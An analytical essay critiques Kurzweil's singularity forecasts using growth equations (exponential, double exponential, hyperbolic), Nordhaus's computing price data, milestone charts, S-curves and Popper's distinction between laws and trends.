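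In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) asks anyone who predicts a singularity to name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He warns that "accelerating" is ambiguous. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 gains more at each step, but its percentage growth is constant. Exponential growth accelerates only in this weaker sense, and Thorstad thinks it is often too slow for an explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

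Walsh also points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line when intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. Unlike calculations per second, intelligence has no agreed scale, so "exponential growth in intelligence" is a weak claim until someone defines the units. A finite-time singularity is more robust, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity on the same date.

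### Why an exponential has no knee

The "knee" that Kurzweil sees in exponential growth moves with the edge of the chart because an exponential keeps the same shape at every scale, as the blog post *singularity is near* (2005) points out.

If a quantity doubles every two years and is plotted on an ordinary chart with its last value at the top, its height s years before the end is 2^(−s/2) of the chart's height. That fraction depends only on the distance from the right-hand edge, not on the date. If the knee is defined as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, it always lies 6.6 years before the chart ends.

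Changing the units has the same effect. If we count in millions instead of billions, every value becomes a thousand times larger, and

1,000 × 2^(t/2) = 2^((t + 19.9)/2).

The right-hand side is the original curve moved twenty years earlier, so if the vertical axis covers the same range of numbers in the new units, any knee we had marked also moves twenty years earlier. But a hyperbolic curve such as 1/(T − t) still goes to infinity at T when we multiply it by a thousand, because that date is a property of the growth itself and doesn't depend on the choice of axis.

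Kelly argued more broadly in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that anyone who plots an exponential up to the present sees a near-vertical rise there, so the Singularity would have seemed just as close in 1800. Kurzweil conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and relied instead on the Arpanet example. That example answers Kelly, but only by using a threshold to set the date.

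Kelly's argument strictly applies only to simple exponentials, which have a constant doubling time. The doubling time of Kurzweil's fitted curve keeps shrinking, so a reader could tell 1900 from 2045 from the shape of the curve alone, though no single year stands out.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis argues that natural processes that look exponential always turn out to be S-curves. He interprets the knee as the point where the S-curve starts to fall below the exponential, and says that only about a tenfold increase remains by then. This follows from the standard equation for an S-curve, in which the percentage shortfall from the exponential equals the percentage of the limit already reached. When the curve is 10 per cent below the exponential, it has reached a tenth of its limit. A knee of this kind would be a sign that growth is about to slow down rather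 than speed up, though this depends on there being a limit nearby.

### Kurzweil's differential equations

If the shape of an exponential contains no break, the reason to expect one has to come from whatever drives the growth. Kurzweil proposes a small model of this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. V is the number of calculations per second that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

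V = c₁W.

He also assumes that computers help people to learn, so the knowledge gained in each unit of time, written dW/dt, is proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V.

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. People gain a fixed fraction of their existing knowledge each year, so knowledge grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it:

W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t).

If c₁c₂ is 0.35 a year, both double about every two years. But Kurzweil believed that the doubling time had been shrinking for a century, and this model keeps it constant. He therefore adds N, the money people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially as well:

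N = c₃ × e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV.

The combined equation is

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t) × W.

The fraction of knowledge gained each year is now c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)),

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets. This is double exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek's term for growth whose rate rises without limit over time is a "Type I growth explosion", and they reserve "Type II" for growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. On his own equations, then, Kurzweil predicts Type I.

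In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil incorrectly wrote the solution as (C^(at))^(bt) and called it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this is only C^(abt²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount every decade, whereas that of a double exponential rises by the same factor. Sandberg repeats the error in his summary of the model, but the 2005 appendix has the correct solution. The error does not affect Kurzweil's dates, which come from a separate formula, a true double exponential fitted to actual machines.

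However, the model and the fitted formula give different doubling times. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. On AI Impacts's reconstruction, Kurzweil expected spending to grow about tenfold between 2005 and 2030. The doubling time would then fall by the same factor, from about fourteen months to six weeks, but in the fitted formula it falls only to ten months. So the model's equations suggest why a price curve might bend upward, but the curve he extends to 2045 cannot come from them.

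Sandberg objects that Kurzweil makes spending, N, depend only on time. Kurzweil's own law says that people devote more resources to a technology because it has become more cost-effective, which makes spending depend on knowledge, W. If spending is proportional to knowledge, dW/dt becomes proportional to W × W, and W goes to infinity at a finite date. Sandberg says any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would do this. That is slightly too strong, because spending that rises only with the logarithm of knowledge gives a double exponential, which never reaches infinity at a finite date. But Kurzweil's verbal argument does not specify such a weak response, so, taken at face value, it can lead to the mathematical singularity that he says he does not mean.

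### An exponent slightly above one

To see how little it takes, suppose that knowledge grows in proportion to some power a of its present level. Let it start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously:

dW/dt = 0.1 × W^a.

When a is 1, this is exponential growth. For any other value the solution is

W = (1 − 0.1 × (a − 1) × t)^(−1/(a − 1)).

If a is greater than 1, the bracket shrinks to zero after 10/(a − 1) years. W is the bracket raised to a negative power, so W goes to infinity at that time.

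| Exponent a | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 90 years | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.59-fold | 58-fold | 613-fold | never |
| 1 | 2.72-fold | 148-fold | 8,103-fold | never |
| 1.1 | 2.87-fold | 1,024-fold | 10 billion-fold | year 100 |
| 1.5 | 4-fold | – | – | year 20 |
| 2 | infinite | – | – | year 10 |

The exponent a determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. At a = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. At a = 1.1, the first takes 6.7 years and each later one takes 6.7 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. At a = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion.

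Early data barely distinguish a = 1 from a = 1.1. After ten years the two curves differ by less than 6 per cent, and real computing prices swing by far more than that over a year or two. Fifty years of data would separate them only if we knew the initial growth rate exactly. Anyone fitting a curve has to estimate that rate too, and an exponential growing at 13.9 per cent a year starts at the same point as the a = 1.1 curve and meets it again in year 50. Between those points the curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.8. By year 100, however, the exponential has grown about a millionfold and the a = 1.1 curve is infinite.

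### Moravec's equations

Kurzweil assumes that V = c₁W, which means that each new piece of knowledge adds the same amount of computing power. He calls this conservative, because in practice innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out the case where each discovery multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W in units chosen to make the constants disappear.

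If a fixed number of people make discoveries at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is the familiar exponential improvement of computers. If computers make all the discoveries, dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative at first and V becomes infinite when t reaches zero. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two contributions:

dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

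The 1 stands for the work of people and V for the work of computers. To put this in years, suppose computing power doubles every two years as long as people do nearly all the work.

| Years before the singularity | Computers' contribution, relative to people's | Growth rate, relative to its early value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 12 | 1.6% | 1.016 |
| 6 | 14% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 |
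| 1 | 241% | 3.4 |

Twelve years before computing power becomes infinite in this model, it is growing less than 2 per cent faster than it always has. A chart of prices would show a straight line on a logarithmic axis until the last few years. A steady curve therefore neither proves that no break is coming nor provides evidence that one is. It would be more useful to observe the share of the research that computers do, which a price chart does not record.

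Moravec decided that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or weakens its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computation. Under weaker assumptions, he found that the singularity remained with V = e^√W but disappeared with V = W, which makes knowledge grow exponentially. He then let both the number of computers and the power of each grow in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power was W². Knowledge became W = tan(t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2. To his surprise, the boundary between growth with and without a singularity lay somewhere between V = W and V = W². He could not solve the equations in that region because of the constant human contribution. Without that contribution, the calculation above shows that any power of W greater than 1 produces a singularity.

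Sandberg gives two cases that lie even closer to the border. If dW/dt = W × (1 + ln W), where ln is the natural logarithm, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential. Squaring the logarithm changes the solution to exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at a finite time, so only this second equation contains a singularity. The two equations would be very hard to distinguish in practice because a logarithm grows so slowly.

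### Why Kurzweil stops short of infinity

Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed these equations in a "singularity math trialogue" published on Kurzweil's website. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil told the others that he could see little theoretical justification for setting the growth rate of knowledge to a power of knowledge greater than 1. In his 2005 appendix, Kurzweil sets out the singular equations, including dW/dt = W^a, but rejects them because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy seem to be finite. He also says that the trends so far match a double exponential.

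Because resources are finite, growth cannot follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity, but it could be following one now and could stay on it until something drastic happened. Sandberg makes this point against Hakenes and Irmen, two economists who reject every growth equation that implies infinite knowledge in finite time. He notes that physicists still use theories of gravity that contain singularities, and take the infinity as a sign of where the theory stops applying. Finite resources also count against Kurzweil's preferred curve. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. Kurzweil replied in 2001 that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century, but a defender of hyperbolic growth can say the same about most of a hyperbola's rise.

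Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, agrees with Kurzweil in rejecting the singular equations. He writes in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, saying that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Writers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population, for example. Christiano accepts that limits will eventually stop the acceleration. He thinks the practical question is whether growth can first reach 10 or 100 per cent a year, since most people would call that a singularity whether or not the underlying equation contains one.

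Kurzweil's second reason, the fit to past data, is weaker than it sounds, because hyperbolic growth also fits the three doubling times he reported in 2001. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero. A straight line from three years in 1930, the middle of his first period, to one year in 2000 gives 2.2 years in 1958, the middle of his second. A double exponential through the same end points gives 1.9 years, and Kurzweil reported two. But the straight line reaches zero in 2035, when computing power would become infinite, and this requires an exponent a of only about 1.04.

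Later data distinguish the hyperbola from the double exponential. Around 2014, the hyperbola implies a doubling time of seven months and the double exponential implies ten, but Kurzweil's own figures for 2005 to 2023 average sixteen. Prices have improved more slowly than either curve predicts, and the hyperbola is further off. Kurzweil was right to reject the hyperbola as a description of computing prices, but he could not have established this from the data he had in 2001.

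He also needed a theoretical reason for growth to be faster than exponential but not singular, and he found it in networks. A network with n users serves n people, and he suggests that its value to each of them rises with the logarithm of n, so its total value is proportional to n × log n. Doubling the internet from one million to two million users would then make it about 5 per cent more valuable to each of them. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had put the total value at n², which would make it twice as valuable to each user. Kurzweil considers this overstated, since his own benefit from the internet does not double when its size does. He carries the logarithm over to knowledge:

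dW/dt = W + W ln W.

This is the first of Sandberg's two borderline cases, and it gives a double exponential. (The appendix gives the solution as exp(e^t), leaving out the −1, which makes it too large by a constant factor of e.)

The logarithm is plausible for the value of a network to its users, but Kurzweil does not explain why the speed at which knowledge produces new knowledge should follow the same rule. The choice matters because Metcalfe's square would produce a singularity. He also does not say that the new equation replaces his earlier explanation. In the model with N, the growth rate rises because spending rises and would stop rising if budgets levelled off, whereas in the network version it would keep rising on a constant budget. Both produce a double exponential, so a century of prices that fitted one would also fit the other.

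### Where the exponent could come from

One way to get an exponent is to make assumptions about how research works. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff did this in 1985, in a model that Sandberg describes. It starts when machines reach roughly human ability at research. Money then buys artificial researchers, who join a fixed number of human computer scientists, and C is the size of the whole community relative to its starting size. Solomonoff assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles faster as the community grows, with twice as many researchers halving the doubling time. Together these assumptions give

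dC/dt = A × (C² − 1)/2 + R,

where A reflects the initial doubling time and R is the rate of spending. The square of C makes the community infinite at a finite date. If computing power initially doubles every four years, and spending at first adds as many artificial researchers each year as there were human ones, this takes less than five years. If spending adds only 1 per cent as many, it still takes only about 21.

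The hundredfold cut in spending makes so little difference because most of the growth comes from the feedback, which Solomonoff assumed. He supposed that each doubling would take the same amount of research, however many had come before. If each doubling needed more research than the last, the effective exponent would be lower, possibly 1 or below. In that case, the same machines with the same starting budget would produce fast growth but no singularity.

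World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model by Aghion and colleagues that reduces the issue to a single parameter. A machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on the capability it already has. With decreasing returns, growth fades towards zero, and with increasing returns, capability goes to infinity in finite time. The parameter plays the same role as the exponent a, with the dividing line at 1. It cannot be estimated from Kurzweil's charts, because they record how prices fell while people did nearly all the research, and over that period exponents on either side of 1 produce almost the same curve. Estimating it requires other measurements, mainly of how much additional research each further doubling takes.

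## How the historical data were chosen

Kurzweil selected most of his historical data himself, and an equation fitted to those data is only as good as they are. He plots famous computers to show that computing power has grown faster and faster, and milestones in the history of life and technology to show that this growth continues a much older acceleration. He expects the growth to go on because new technologies have so far replaced those that reached their limits.

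### The 49 machines

Kurzweil based the price curve in his 2001 essay on "49 famous calculators and computers spanning the entire twentieth century". The series runs from the electromechanical tabulators of the US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. He gives no rule for choosing the machines apart from their fame.

Kurzweil also changes the unit on the curve. From 2000 onward, he counts neural network calculations, which need less computing power. He estimates that a hundredfold reduction in the computing power needed is equivalent to about six years of progress. The formula runs smoothly through 2000, so the change does not appear as a step, but a later machine can reach the curve with a hundredth of the ordinary computing power it would otherwise need. The new unit makes sense for comparing computers with brains, but comparisons on this curve between machines from before and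 after 2000 include a hundredfold gain that comes only from the change of unit.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) built a longer series with a clearer rule for what to include. He used 253 devices for which he could find at least basic data on price and performance. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated early machines mainly by how fast they added and later ones by standard test programs, then linked the ratings into one index. To check the links, he had a colleague run simple sums on a Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

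Nordhaus confirms that the cost of a computation, adjusted for inflation, fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, and that the rapid fall began well before the integrated circuit. But his series has a different shape from Kurzweil's. The table converts Nordhaus's rates of cost decline into doubling times and compares them with those from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

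| Period | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear improvement | 3.1 years (in 1922) |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the years before 1945. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing power per dollar grew about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and he finds no statistically clear fall in cost before the war. He warns that his early data are crude, with estimates for some machines differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size could not hide a 6,000-fold gain.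 The two may differ partly because Nordhaus counts the cost of running a machine as well as buying it. Kurzweil's use of famous machines may also matter. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made 780,000 calculating devices between 1911 and 1920. If an ordinary office adding machine was better value than the famous machines of its day, Kurzweil's curve starts too low and therefore rises too much.

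Nordhaus's data bear on Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time for computing keeps shrinking. They show a sharp break around 1944, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators. A smooth curve drawn through a long flat stretch and then a steep one will bend upward, even if growth changed speed only once. After the break, the doubling time lengthened for decades before falling below a year. Nordhaus could not explain this slowdown. Growth was faster after 1980 than between 1945 and 1980, but it sped up abruptly rather than gradually.

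The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of test. Nordhaus compared two popular performance tests on the same 30 personal computers, released over eleven months. One showed an improvement of 24 per cent a year and the other 38 per cent.

### Milestones on a logarithmic chart

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil extends the acceleration back to the origin of life. His "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots the number of years from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with both axes logarithmic. The interval is two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Mammals, upright walking, agriculture and printing come in between, and all the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil concludes that biological evolution and technology are part of one continual acceleration.

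A list of milestones can produce this line even if nothing accelerated. Suppose each milestone is half as old as the one before, so their ages are 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, always half the age of the earlier milestone. More generally, if each milestone is k times as old as the next,

gap = age × (1 − 1/k).

Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − 1/k),

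which is a straight line with a slope of 1.

People who compile such lists tend to produce ages like these because they know more about recent events. If one important event happened every year for the last 10,000 years, a historian might list every event from around ten years ago, a tenth of those from around a hundred years ago and a hundredth of those from around a thousand years ago. The gaps in the list would then be about one, ten and a hundred years, and the chart would show a steady acceleration that never took place. There is also less evidence of older events, since erosion destroys old rocks and few ancient documents survive.

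Modis grouped 302 milestones from various lists into 28 clusters and counted their ages back from 2000. Kurzweil also plots these clusters.

| Milestone | Age in 2000 (years) | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| First multicellular life | 1.0 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First mammals | 210 million | 80 million | 38% |
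| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Writing and the wheel | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |

From the Big Bang to the transistor, each of Kurzweil's milestones is on average 2.1 times as old as the next, and the ratio is always between 1.5 and 4. The chart covers so many powers of ten that a point can be off the line by a factor of two and still appear to be on it.

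The line also has to end at the date the list was compiled, because the ages are counted back from that date. If we delete everything after 1900 from Modis's list and count back from 1900, the printing press is 439 years old and the gap to the next milestone is 72 per cent of its age. The invention of zero is 1,340 years old, and the gap after it is 67 per cent of its age. Older milestones hardly move, and the line is still roughly straight, but it now ends at 1900. Kelly's complaint in The Technium that the singularity is always near "and never comes" applies especially well to a chart built this way.

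A slope of 1 means that milestones arrive at a rate inversely proportional to the time left before the end date, which is hyperbolic growth. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, credits Kurzweil as one of the first to arrange major evolutionary shifts along such a curve. In the text of his book, however, Kurzweil says that the rate of these shifts doubles every decade, which would be exponential growth. On the chart, the rate takes a century to double starting 200 years before the end date and a decade starting 20 years before it, so a doubling time of ten years is correct at only one point on the line.

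If we tried to estimate the end date from the milestones by finding the best-fitting year, nearly all the evidence would have to come from the last few milestones, whose importance is also the hardest to judge. Earlier milestones would add little, because moving the end date from 2000 to 2045 makes the printing press only 8 per cent older and agriculture 0.2 per cent older.

### Fifteen lists and one point of view

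The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. The chart gives this objection some support. It has separate points for primates, the superfamily that contains the apes, the family Hominidae and the genus *Homo*, each a narrower branch of human ancestry, but only one point for the telephone, electricity and radio combined. Someone tracing the evolution of insects would have marked different events in the same period.

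Kurzweil already replies to such objections in his 2005 book, where he plots fifteen lists of key events from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ on dates and on which events matter, which makes the line thicker but leaves it straight. He argues that the acceleration therefore doesn't depend on his own selection of events.

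Modis, who had collected these data for his own research, considers only twelve of the fifteen lists independent. He supplied the dates for one list and made another from his own guesses, and the other lists heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covers the whole span with its own dates. Most of the others come from specialists who each covered a limited period. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses Kurzweil of failing to verify data or estimate uncertainties.

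Even twelve independent lists would not rule out hindsight as an explanation. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one person's odd choices produced the line, but all the compilers looked back from about the same date, with much the same fossils and documents. They could all have given too much weight to recent events, so their agreement does not show that milestones really came faster over time. Lists from different dates would be a better test. Hindsight could not explain the result if encyclopaedias from 1800, 1900 and 2000 all gave lines that ended in about the same year, but it would be the obvious explanation if each line ended at the date of publication.

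Modis himself suggests that society's fading memory of older events would be enough to explain the pattern, and he mentions someone who told him to add Facebook, saying it was as important as the internet. Some acceleration is surely real, since stone tools survive well and changed very slowly compared with modern machines. But we cannot tell from the chart how much, because a steady rate of change would produce the same line if older records had faded.

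Modis also used the milestones to make a forecast. He assumed that they were all about equally important and defined the change each one brought as its importance divided by the time until the next. He then fitted two curves to these values. On the exponential curve, change grows by the same factor at each milestone, so the next milestones should have come in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022. On the other curve, change rises and then falls, like the growth rate of an S-curve, and the next milestone comes around 2033.

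In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that the exponential trend required three milestones by 2018 and that none appeared. What counts as a milestone is partly his judgment, and other people might include advances in AI. But the exponential fit to the milestones also implies a world-changing event every six days in 2022, which nobody could have overlooked. Kurzweil did not predict this rate himself. The missing events count against the exponential fit, but they do not confirm the S-curve, whose next milestone is not yet due.

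### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he expects a new one to take over every time. He says this has happened "at least four times" in computing, as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

Four successful transitions are not many. If each successor had only an even chance of arriving before growth stalled, all four would still arrive in time one time in sixteen. With a three-in-four chance each, all four would do so nearly one time in three.

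The transitions also came close together. In Nordhaus's data, relay machines appear in 1939, vacuum-tube machines in 1942, transistor machines in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. The relay machines span only about five years, so vacuum tubes probably replaced them because they were much faster, before relays had reached a limit. Computers have used integrated circuits since 1971. The typical cost of a computation fell about 770,000-fold from manual calculation to the 1970s, and about another four-million-fold by the early 2000s. Much of the improvement therefore came within one paradigm, which gives little indication of what will happen when that paradigm is exhausted.

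In 2001 Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. AI chips in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, although manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers.

Modis argues that a chain of S-curves usually forms part of a larger S-curve. In the standard equation for such a curve,

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M),

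X is the level reached, M is the ceiling and α is the initial growth rate. Growth starts slowly because there is little to build on, and it slows again near the ceiling because little is left to achieve. Modis cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. In both cases the small S-curves add up to a large one.

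Modis argues that shorter product cycles can be a sign that growth is running out. He calculates that the small S-curves making up a larger one get longer until the larger curve reaches its midpoint, then get shorter. Windows XP had the longest life of Microsoft's operating systems, and its successor Vista lasted 57 per cent as long. Windows 7 appeared to be heading for 53 per cent, and Modis estimated in 2012 that Windows technology would soon be between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence, interpreting ever shorter gaps between innovations as acceleration. However, a company's release dates also depend on its marketing plans, and three products are too few to settle the question.

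Modis's own examples show how hard it is to find an S-curve's ceiling. His curve for world population since 1900 is already flattening, but his curve for the last two thousand years rises to 1.75 trillion people by 2700, give or take 75 per cent. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent of the population to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

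Some technologies stop improving on their main measure. The propeller-driven Douglas DC-3, an airliner that entered service in 1936, cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour, and the jet-powered Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at over 900. If speed had continued to triple every 22 years, airliners would have reached 24,000 kilometres an hour by 2024, but they still cruise at about 900. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few airlines wanted it because it used so much fuel and made so much noise. Modis expects that people will likewise stop wanting more computing power, just as they stopped demanding thinner pocket calculators.

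Airliner speed is a counterexample to Kurzweil's 2001 claim that his law "applies to all of technology". It is weaker evidence against a law restricted to information technology. People have so far kept finding uses for cheaper computing, whereas most passengers would not pay what supersonic flight cost.

Growth rates can help to distinguish a chain of S-curves from a single one. On a single S-curve the percentage growth rate is α(1 − X/M), which only falls. In a chain it falls as each technology ages and recovers when the next takes over. In Nordhaus's series, the rate at which computing became cheaper fell from about 45 per cent a year in the decade after 1945 to 22 per cent in the decade after 1975, then rose to 74 per cent, a recovery that a single S-curve cannot produce. However, the recovery came well into the microprocessor era, not when one of Kurzweil's paradigms replaced another.

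A large S-curve made of small ones also allows such recoveries, though later peaks in the growth rate should tend to be lower than earlier peaks. The rise from 45 to 74 per cent is evidence against Modis on this point, but two peaks are not enough to establish a pattern. Growth rates are also uninformative early on, because an S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its initial rate. To rule out a large S-curve, we would need to know the limit for computing as a whole from physics or demand, independently of the curve.

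The arrival of a particular successor is easier to observe. In Nordhaus's data, the first transistor computers appear five years before the last vacuum-tube machines, and the first microprocessors eight years before the last machines built from separate transistors. If the next transition follows the same pattern, computers based on the new technology will be running several years before the last silicon integrated-circuit computers appear.

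## Law, trend or mechanism

Kurzweil calls acceleration a law. If he is right, we have no more reason to ask whether it will continue than to ask whether gravity will. If it is only a trend, it could stop when circumstances change, and anyone using it to make a forecast for 2045 needs some reason to think circumstances won't change before then.

### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper drew this distinction in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows a fixed course that we can discover and predict. In passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he gives the example of a law that every thread of a certain structure breaks under any weight above one pound. It is a law because it covers every such thread at any time. If someone hangs two pounds on one of these threads, that is an initial condition. We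 need both the law and the initial condition to predict that the thread will break.

A trend describes what has happened in one place over one period. Popper accepts that trends exist and that we can sometimes explain them, but an explained trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. For example, Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which Popper says we should hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thinks the central mistake of historicists is to treat trends as unconditional. To find a trend's conditions, we have to imagine circumstances in which it would disappear, which a historicist who firmly believes in the trend can't do.

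The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes Popper's remark that observing "trends such as technical progress" helped to inspire historicism. He also argued that astronomers' success with eclipses is a poor model for predicting history. The solar system is isolated and repetitive, so its conditions stay the same, but human society is neither.

Kurzweil states his principle as a law, writing in his 2001 essay that exponential growth is "a feature of any evolutionary process". We can test a universal claim only on new cases, and he offers two, life and technology. But he also regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which leaves one case. Popper held that watching one unique process cannot test a law or show how the process will continue. He wrote that we could not predict that a caterpillar will become a butterfly by watching only that caterpillar grow,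 however carefully.

Individual technologies supply more cases, but they don't all improve. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined cost records for 66 technologies and found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of them. After inflation, coal cost about as much when they wrote as in 1890, and electricity from new nuclear plants cost two or three times as much as when the industry began. Kurzweil can restrict his law to information technology, where the record is much better. In the same data, the price of a transistor fell by 39 per cent a year, hard disk storage by 44 per cent and DNA sequencing by 57 per cent, while the prices of most chemicals fell by less than 10 per cent. But the restricted law then summarises the progress of these technologies so far without identifying what would stop it.

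Popper had a more ambitious argument against predicting history. He argued that knowledge affects the course of history, and that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because it would then already have it. This is a good argument against predicting the content of a discovery. Kurzweil mostly predicts the effect of discoveries on a price, which may be possible without knowing what they will be, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which. Popper's argument also leaves room for laws of some kind. The philosopher Hudelson, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, objected that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist.

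On the most charitable reading, Kurzweil has found an explained trend and mistakenly called it a law. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) comes close to listing the conditions the trend needs. One is the "order" that a process has already built up, such as the software engineers use to design new chips. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies new options to try. For technology, this means human ingenuity and changing markets. Popper's complaint fits well here, because Kurzweil calls these resources "relatively unbounded" without asking what would bring them to an end.

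### Kurzweil's three causes

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. The philosopher of science James Woodward connects causes with interventions. If spending causes progress, changing spending and nothing else should change progress. Someone who claims to have found a mechanism should therefore be able to identify its parts, measure them separately from the pattern they are supposed to explain, and work out when the pattern would fail.

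The first nuclear reactor meets all these requirements. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started it on 2 December 1942 by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone with only the readings would have expected the same after the next pull. But Fermi understood how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average, and that pulling the rod out another twelve inches would raise this number above one. He announced that the count would now climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

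Kurzweil's first cause is that better tools help people build better tools. He points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they used computers to work out many details of the next generation. This certainly happens, but we need to know how strong the effect is. In Kurzweil's equations, the feedback runs through W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. W has no unit, and he can only infer it from the price curve, so the curve cannot confirm that knowledge grew as the model requires. He also gives no way to measure "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose, adding that a simpler theory can have more of it than a complicated one.

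His second cause, that success attracts money, is easier to test because we can count dollars and his equations predict what a change in spending would do. Halving the budget would halve the growth rate of knowledge, so computing power would take twice as long to double. If spending were otherwise steady, halving it for four years would delay every later milestone by two years, because nobody makes up the lost research.

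By contrast, Kurzweil writes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that after each recession, including the Great Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without one. He doesn't claim this for computing, and his own equations would be wrong if computing did snap back after a cut in research. Farmer and Lafond compared two models of technology costs. In one, costs fluctuate around a fixed line and return to it. In the other, each shock moves the whole future path, so forecasts have to start from the latest cost. The second model gave better forecasts on average. This result is consistent with Kurzweil's equations but hard to reconcile with his refusal to move his dates, since a few unusually good or bad years should change them.

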